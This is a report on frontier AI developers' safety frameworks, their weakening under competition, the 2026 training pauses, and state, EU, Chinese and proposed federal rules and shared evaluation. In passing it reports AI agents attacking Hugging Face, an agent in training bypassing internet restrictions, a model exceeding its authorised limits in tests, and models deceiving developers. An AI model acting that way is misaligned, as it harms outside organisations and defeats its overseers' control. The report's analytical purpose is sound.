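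Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because a pause would have shown that Anthropic took a danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice, and a report admitting high risk won't attract as much attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break or use an exception to avoid. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

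Their judgement is reasonable if the pledge was never credible. The critics' best reply is that the pledge affected behaviour before anyone had to pause. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and a company has less reason to hurry with safeguards if missing the deadline no longer stops a launch.

### Weaker rules and shorter tests elsewhere

Anthropic was not alone, since the Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

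Companies have also been accused of breaking rules that were still in force. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as High in cyber capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

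That same month, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the old evaluations applied, then said Google had done more tests, which it had not published. In a third example, xAI released its coding model despite the company's own limit on lying.

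OpenAI pointed to the wording of its framework, Google to earlier tests, and xAI to the model's purpose. None of them blamed a rival. The wish to release quickly may have influenced all three, but their explanations are not evidence that it did.

Other changes had technical explanations. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the longest interval between its full rounds of dangerous-capability tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests. It had just missed one deadline by three days. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the biological threat involved many people getting around a model's filters, so a few employees who might steal the model added little risk. The argument is plausible, but the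 change made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic first applied it to a model eight days later.

The evidence that companies spend less time on testing is weaker. The Decoder mentions reports, shortly before OpenAI's April 2025 framework, that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by more detailed reviews, and automation can save time without reducing the number of tests. But automation can't do much to speed up a trial that measures how much a model helps people in a laboratory. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI did not rush every outside test of its next major model.

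### How safety frameworks spread

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it hoped to start a race to the top. OpenAI published a framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a framework. Williams and colleagues had counted 13 organisations because they included Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute.

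The frameworks vary a great deal in content.

| Element | Companies that include it, out of 12 | Does xAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | No |

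METR made this count before Anthropic's rewrite, so it includes the old pause pledge. It also records only whether an element is present, so a vague provision counts as much as a strict one.

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, 12 frameworks had been published, so at least eight signatories, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had not kept their promise. xAI published its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline, following a February draft that consisted largely of placeholders.

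Anthropic deserves some credit for the spread of safety frameworks, but the order of publication alone doesn't show how much. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so companies may have been following METR rather than Anthropic. Google DeepMind published its first framework eight months after Anthropic's, in the same month as the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. These companies' public promise to meet a deadline explains their frameworks at least as well as competition over safety does.

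The evidence of a race to the top is better for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic turned on strong filters for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and both GPT-5 and Grok 4 had biology filters by 20 August. Anthropic's published research had made such filters easier to copy. But the three companies' models had reached similar levels of biological knowledge at about the same time, so each company may have had its own reasons to act.

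A race to the top also has limits, however it began. Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic's example and xAI took 23, which is a long time in an industry where a model can be out of date in six months. A more basic objection from Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is that competition can push companies to be safer but can't ensure that none of them acts unsafely. If nine of ten developers adopt a good filter and the tenth releases an equally capable model without one, an attacker will use the tenth developer's model. Adler also objects to companies "grading their own homework", a problem that remains even if every company has a framework.

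### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that companies still make real sacrifices for safety comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for stronger precautions. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold in cyber capability.

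For two weeks, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

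OpenAI paused a second time in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Meta also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

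Companies gave up more by making these decisions than by publishing a framework. The decisions also undermine the claim that no company can slow down alone. In early 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that doing so was impossible without regulation, according to Semafor. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge that February. In April it made clear that it was still free to pause, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), and that summer it voluntarily paused some of its work.

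OpenAI's framework may have made a difference. It requires safeguards for a model with Critical capability during development as well as at release. Early evidence about Astra therefore gave the company a written reason to slow down before launch.

However, the pauses were short and partial, whereas meeting the highest security standards in Anthropic's old policy might have taken years. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reacting to failures of their own systems, which had damaged outside organisations and could lead to lawsuits. A company may stop to fix a problem that threatens its own business but still be unwilling to wait when the danger is mainly to others.

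### What drove the changes

The table lists the main changes and the reasons the companies gave. "Up" means stricter or more widespread precautions and "down" means weaker promises.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First safety framework | Up | To push itself to build safeguards and encourage others |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Broader competitor clause | Down | Its own added risk would be small |
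| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made its protocols depend partly on others' | Down | No detailed reason |
| February 2025 | Meta | First framework, with thresholds relative to other models | Up | No detailed reason for the comparison |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added a competitor clause | Down | A rival's release limits what its safeguards can achieve |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Down | They matter little to the threats concerned |
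| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger biological safeguards for Opus 4 | Up | It could not rule out dangerous capability |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removed the sentence about others' protocols | Up | None known |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pause pledge | Down | Ambiguous tests, politics and requirements it could not meet alone |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training | Up | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capability |
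| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Up | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests |

Most of the downward changes involve competitors, but no company named a newer developer in its stated reasons. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", Anthropic's to "another actor", and Kaplan spoke only of competitors. In February 2026 the companies closest to Anthropic were OpenAI and Google, with DeepSeek well behind, so Kaplan's remark about rivals "blazing ahead" fits the other established developers better than it fits newcomers.

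Newer developers have a clearer role in the rules about open models. Microsoft's framework includes open-weights models in its baseline, and Google DeepMind's allows weaker security when a similar model is already public. Any capable open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai can affect those comparisons, even if neither company mentions it. But open models from Meta, OpenAI and Google can affect them too.

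The dates add little evidence that newcomers caused these changes. Anthropic broadened its clause three months before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Google DeepMind added its sentence about others' protocols 15 days after R1, which suggests a response, but the Seoul deadline fell in the same month and may explain the timing instead. OpenAI added its clause about three months after R1, so R1 could have influenced it. Google DeepMind then removed its sentence two months after xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the opposite of what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

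OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work within weeks of the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a close rival on general benchmarks. But K3 lagged in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the main danger that led to OpenAI's first pause, so OpenAI may have felt it had time to pause.

Anthropic's rewrite partly fits a race driven by expectations, because the company weakened a promise in case of a situation that it said had not happened. But the promise was about future models, and the company kept its existing protections. The changes to frameworks are fairly good evidence that competition has made companies less willing to make binding commitments in advance. They are much weaker evidence that competition has reduced the precautions companies take today, and even weaker evidence that newer developers are responsible.

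Politics may have mattered as much as competition from any rival. Anthropic treats the lack of regulation as outside its control, but Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and were to blame for the race. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes it can't keep strict promises unless others do too, it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

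## Legal minimum standards and whom they cover

A legal minimum standard, or floor, requires certain precautions of every company it covers. A careful company then has less to fear from careless rivals, provided the law covers those rivals and officials can detect violations.

### How a common floor stops a race

In the two-developer example from the first section, each developer earns 1 more by being hasty than by being careful, whatever the other does. With a fine of 2 for haste, each earns 1 more by being careful, so both are careful and each earns 3 instead of 2.

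The fine has to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If officials catch only one breach in four, a fine of 2 costs a hasty developer 0.5 on average, which is less than it gains. The fine would have to exceed 4 to change its behaviour.

The fine also has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, A is careful and earns 1, while B is hasty and earns 4. Without the law, both would have been hasty and A would have earned 2, so a company has good reason to oppose a rule that doesn't cover its rivals.

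In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that when buyers can't judge quality, they won't pay extra for it, so good sellers leave the market. A minimum standard can help by keeping out the worst sellers. But Leland also found that an industry allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high, because having fewer competitors lets existing sellers charge more.

In Uri Ronnen's 1991 model, two companies choose their quality and then compete on price. They normally choose very different levels, because similar products would lead to a price war. A modest minimum standard forces the worse company to improve. The better one then improves too, to stay distinct, so the standard starts a small race to the top. The gap still narrows, which makes price competition tougher. Buyers gain, but the better company earns less and so has a reason to resist the standard.

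Both models concern quality that buyers want, but much of the harm from AI could fall on people other than the buyers. This strengthens the case for a minimum standard. It also makes Ronnen's race to the top less likely, since customers may not pay a leader to exceed a standard that mainly protects others.

### What the American state laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. It classes a frontier developer as "large" if the developer and companies under common control with it together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

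A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. If this law had been in force in July 2025, xAI could not have waited six weeks to publish such results for Grok 4. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Both groups must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

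SB 53 requires companies to disclose a framework describing how they define dangerous capabilities and respond to them, and to follow it. Companies choose the thresholds and responses themselves, so the law doesn't set a level of safety. If Gallagher is right that OpenAI ignored its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, that would now violate state law. This makes frameworks more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less in them.

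One definition helps prevent the erosion that competitor clauses can cause. When judging catastrophic risk, a company may disregard information that is already publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, but it can't argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count only if it had caused catastrophic harm, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

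The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including both size tests. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a state office, name their main owners and share the office's running costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026).

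Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit checks whether a large developer has complied with the law. Because companies write their own frameworks, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because leading developers offer their models in all three states.

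### Rules in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

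A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duties. Much of what a developer prepares goes to regulators rather than the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also notes. Mistral may therefore have safety documents that the AI Safety Index could not consider.

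China regulates services rather than models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator. A national standard for testing services calls for at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The rules apply regardless of size, so a Chinese start-up faces the same ones as Alibaba. The tests concentrate on political content, discrimination and similar harms, and do much less to establish whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

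| Law | Entry test | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 calculations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, published risk results, incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus registration and faster incident reports | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
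| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California; full duties above $500 million | Similar, plus annual outside audits | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 calculations for the strictest duties | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
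| China's generative AI rules | Any service for the public in mainland China | Content rules; assessment and filing for influential services | August 2023 | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If skipping tests saves $20 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine removes a twentieth of the gain. The bad publicity of a lawsuit might deter a company more. Both California and New York considered heavier fines. California made a late cut in its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the state legislature. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the EU's formula, a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million.

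Under California's SB 53, a smaller developer that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty for not complying applies only to large frontier developers.

### Which developers are above the thresholds

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, but outsiders can often estimate it. The usual method is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, then by 6. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses about 49 billion parameters per token and trained on at least 32 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9 × 10^24 calculations.

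The table's figures for the Chinese models were calculated with this method. The figure for Llama comes from Meta, and those for Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

| Developer and model | Training calculations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 50 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including X |
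| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral, Large 2 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Probably not in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.9 × 10^25 | Borderline | No | Not published |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0.7 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 0.5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 0.3 × 10^25 | No | No | Probably not |

These figures are rough, and those for the Chinese models leave out training after the first main run, which counts toward the legal thresholds. If that later training doubled V4 Pro's total, the model would be well above the EU threshold but at less than a fifth of the American one. Some of the models are also old. Moonshot AI's K3 probably used more computing than K2, but would have needed over 30 times as much as K2 to reach 10^26.

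Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish how much computing they use to train their flagship models. Outsiders generally assume that the strongest ones exceed 10^26 operations, and each company earns billions of dollars a year, so all three should face the full American duties. xAI does too, almost regardless of its own sales, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates and xAI bought the social network X in 2025. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, so the company might meet the revenue test in the same way if it ever passed the computing test.

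Of the five newer developers, only xAI clearly faces the full state duties, and it had already published a safety framework before SB 53 passed. The laws have the least effect on the newer developers that disclose the least. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, but DeepSeek could release it without publishing any dangerous-capability tests because California's law applies based on the computing used to train a model, not on what the model can do.

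The amount of computing used to train a model was once a reasonable proxy for its capability, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's skills without repeating its training. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If Michael Kratsios is right that Moonshot AI trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, K3 might have met that definition. But the heavier duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, and New York dropped the distillation clause before the law took effect.

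California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that such companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who meets them, which they mostly can't at present.

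### Foreign developers and open weights

Being based abroad doesn't exempt a company. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois. Publishing a model's weights counts as a release, because the laws define release to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. If a Chinese company published an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the laws would apply on paper.

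Collecting a fine from that company would be much harder. A state's attorney general would have to sue it, and a company with no American staff or property could ignore the judgment. The state laws don't let officials block the model, and they impose duties on its developer, not on American firms that run copies of it. A foreign company that sells heavily to American customers has more to lose than one that releases its model weights for free.

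The EU has somewhat stronger tools. Foreign developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. An order to withdraw an open model, however, would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

The Chinese government has the most power over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai because their staff and offices are in China. However, its generative AI rules protect the public in mainland China and don't cover models that foreigners download and run elsewhere. A common minimum standard for all leading developers would therefore need either Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities or an international agreement, neither of which an American state can provide.

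A law that doesn't cover every developer can still prevent some misuse, because not every attacker can switch to an open model. But it won't remove the competitive pressure on the companies it covers, since some of their rivals can still cut corners on safety.

### Federal bills as of December 2026

The United States has no federal law imposing these duties. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action by September.

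The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 and sets duties by developer size, including model cards and risk management, according to its sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside assessors would judge whether "very large" developers' frameworks and safety practices were adequate. This would fill a gap in the state laws, which require a company to follow its framework but don't test whether it is good enough.

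The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, a month of defiance would cost $300 million, which for many companies would outweigh the gain from an early release.

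The main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, even if the federal standard proved too weak. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

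Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill's prospects are uncertain. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals, none of which has become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Mark Warner proposes a government-led process for testing models.

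The administration has tried to limit state laws without new legislation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor was also a Republican, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines.

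### Do these rules protect large companies from small ones?

The best-known objection to such laws is that large companies promote them because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that would suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups.

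Leland's result partly supports the objection, since companies already in a market gain from a standard that is too high. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also fits the objection. But the established developers did not act together, since OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. And in Ronnen's model, the leading company has a reason to oppose a modest minimum standard. A company's support for a law therefore doesn't show whether it wants safety, protection from rivals, or both.

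Large companies also cite small ones when they oppose regulation. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. In December 2026, he argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This argument supports a single national rule rather than an absence of regulation.

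The cost estimates are poor. CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what a safety framework costs a developer.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, produced a more relevant figure in 2025. He asked AI models to estimate the work involved in complying with an early version of the RAISE Act, and got roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $220,000 to $560,000. Answers from AI models are weak evidence, and these leave out Illinois' audits and the cost of running good safety tests. But the true cost could be several times higher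 and still be small for the companies concerned.

That is because reaching the threshold is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If complying with the law cost $2 million a year, that would be 1.4% of the training cost, and 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. A start-up that could afford to train such a model could therefore also afford the $2 million.

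The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act give the same answer in general terms. Obernolte says the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The entry-barrier objection is therefore weak against the American laws as written. It is stronger against China's rules, which have no size test, and would become stronger in the United States if legislators lowered the threshold enough to cover today's open models.

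### Exempting small companies keeps the gap open

The thresholds that address the objection also let much of the safety gap continue, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. If two companies release equally capable models, and one earns $400 million and the other $600 million, only the second has to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that gives away its model's weights may never earn enough to be covered, however many people use the model.

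The laws also base the threshold on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 will be exempt from the full duties until January 2028. GAO's data on new airlines suggest that rapid growth is a risky period, which is when this rule exempts a company. Trucking regulators, by contrast, audit new companies.

Legislators could base coverage on spending instead of revenue. A spending threshold would immediately cover a young company that raises billions from investors but has few customers, while exempting a small research group. New York's original law did something similar with its $100 million computing threshold. But as training becomes more efficient, a spending threshold will miss cheap, capable models, just as a computing threshold does.

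Basing duties on what a model can do would be better in principle. A company with a weak model would have almost no duties, whatever its size, while one whose model could help make a biological weapon would have extensive duties, even if it had ten employees. But someone has to test the model first, and requiring every small developer to pay for thorough tests would bring back the entry barrier.

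The government could pay for a first round of basic tests for dangerous skills. If each test cost $1 million and 30 models a year came close enough to the frontier to need one, the total would be $30 million a year. Only developers whose models showed these skills would have to pay for more tests and stronger safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI already test some newer developers' models, but no law obliges a developer to wait for the results. For open models, public testing would work as a minimum standard only if developers had to hand over the model some weeks before release, which would delay a small company rather than add to its expenses. A developer outside the country's jurisdiction could still refuse.

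## Shared evaluation and industry bodies

Shared evaluation means testing several developers' models in the same way, so that customers, governments and other developers can see which ones fall short. Legal minimums don't always make this comparison possible. California's SB 53, for example, lets each large developer choose its own tests, so two companies can both obey the law and publish results that nobody can compare.

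A shared test also lets a company check its rivals' safeguards before reacting to them. Suppose a company has ten rivals, of which three have weak safeguards and three others look careless only because they publish little. If the company judges by published documents, it will suspect all six and be wrong about half of them. A shared test that gives the wrong result for one company in ten would on average flag 2.7 of the three weak rivals and 0.7 of the seven sound ones, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be false.

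But better information doesn't always lead to more caution. A shared test could help OpenAI meet the conditions for using its competitor clause. It could also commit Anthropic to more protection if it helped show that all its close rivals could contain catastrophic risk.

### What has to match before results compare

Testers need a common set of tasks, and they have to keep some of the tasks secret because developers can train their models on questions they have seen. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues used as their baseline, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it covers, split between a public set for practice and a private one for official scores. Difficult tasks can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a test based on serious, unpublished software flaws.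 Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 40 of them could cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it.

Testers must also make the same effort to draw out a model's abilities. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a cyberattack, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. One who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing a success, and one who tries a hundred times will almost certainly see one. A developer that tests briefly can therefore honestly report less danger than a rival that tests a similar model thoroughly. A common protocol would set the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

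Unequal access has a similar effect. Testers of a closed model often share one connection with capped use, according to Axios, while anyone with enough computers can test a downloaded model without limit. The open model may then look worse because people tested it more thoroughly. Testers also have to agree on whether to leave a company's filters on, a question that made CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models hard to interpret.

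A common grader can still make more mistakes about one model than another, so testers need to check it against human ratings for each model. They also need rules on what to publish. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, which criminals could use, but keep the evidence for approved auditors. They consult industry partners before publishing results, which reduces the risk of revealing something dangerous but may give companies some influence over results about their own products.

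### The arrangements so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information. Nicholas Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of the agreement are public. The agreement may help members learn from each other, but their customers can't use it to compare models.

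Governments have gone further with testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before release. CAISI has since completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them before release, according to the critical essay *The “Safety” Cartel*. It can test open models from DeepSeek or Z.ai without such an agreement. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release. But by mid-September the government had not published the eligibility rules or the review process, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

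In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's publicly released models. A company that has already run those tests on its own models can compare the results fairly directly, but it also chose the tests and may have trained its models with them in mind. Felstead points out that the exercise covered only models that were already public, so it came too late to affect a release. In September 2026 Elon Musk called for leading companies, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

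#### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to test advanced AI models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The industry would fund the body, its staff would include independent experts, and the US government would oversee it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News.

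OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then a draft executive order on federal oversight had stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce the standards.

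A private body for AI developers would be very different from FINRA, and a developer could choose not to join. American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises it.

The planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models passed a capability threshold that the body would set. Such a threshold would suit cheap but capable models better than the computing thresholds in American state laws. But somebody would have to test the models to see which passed, and the planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

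#### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of a finished model come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, as METR had also warned, and that they reveal little about a developer's monitoring or response to warnings.

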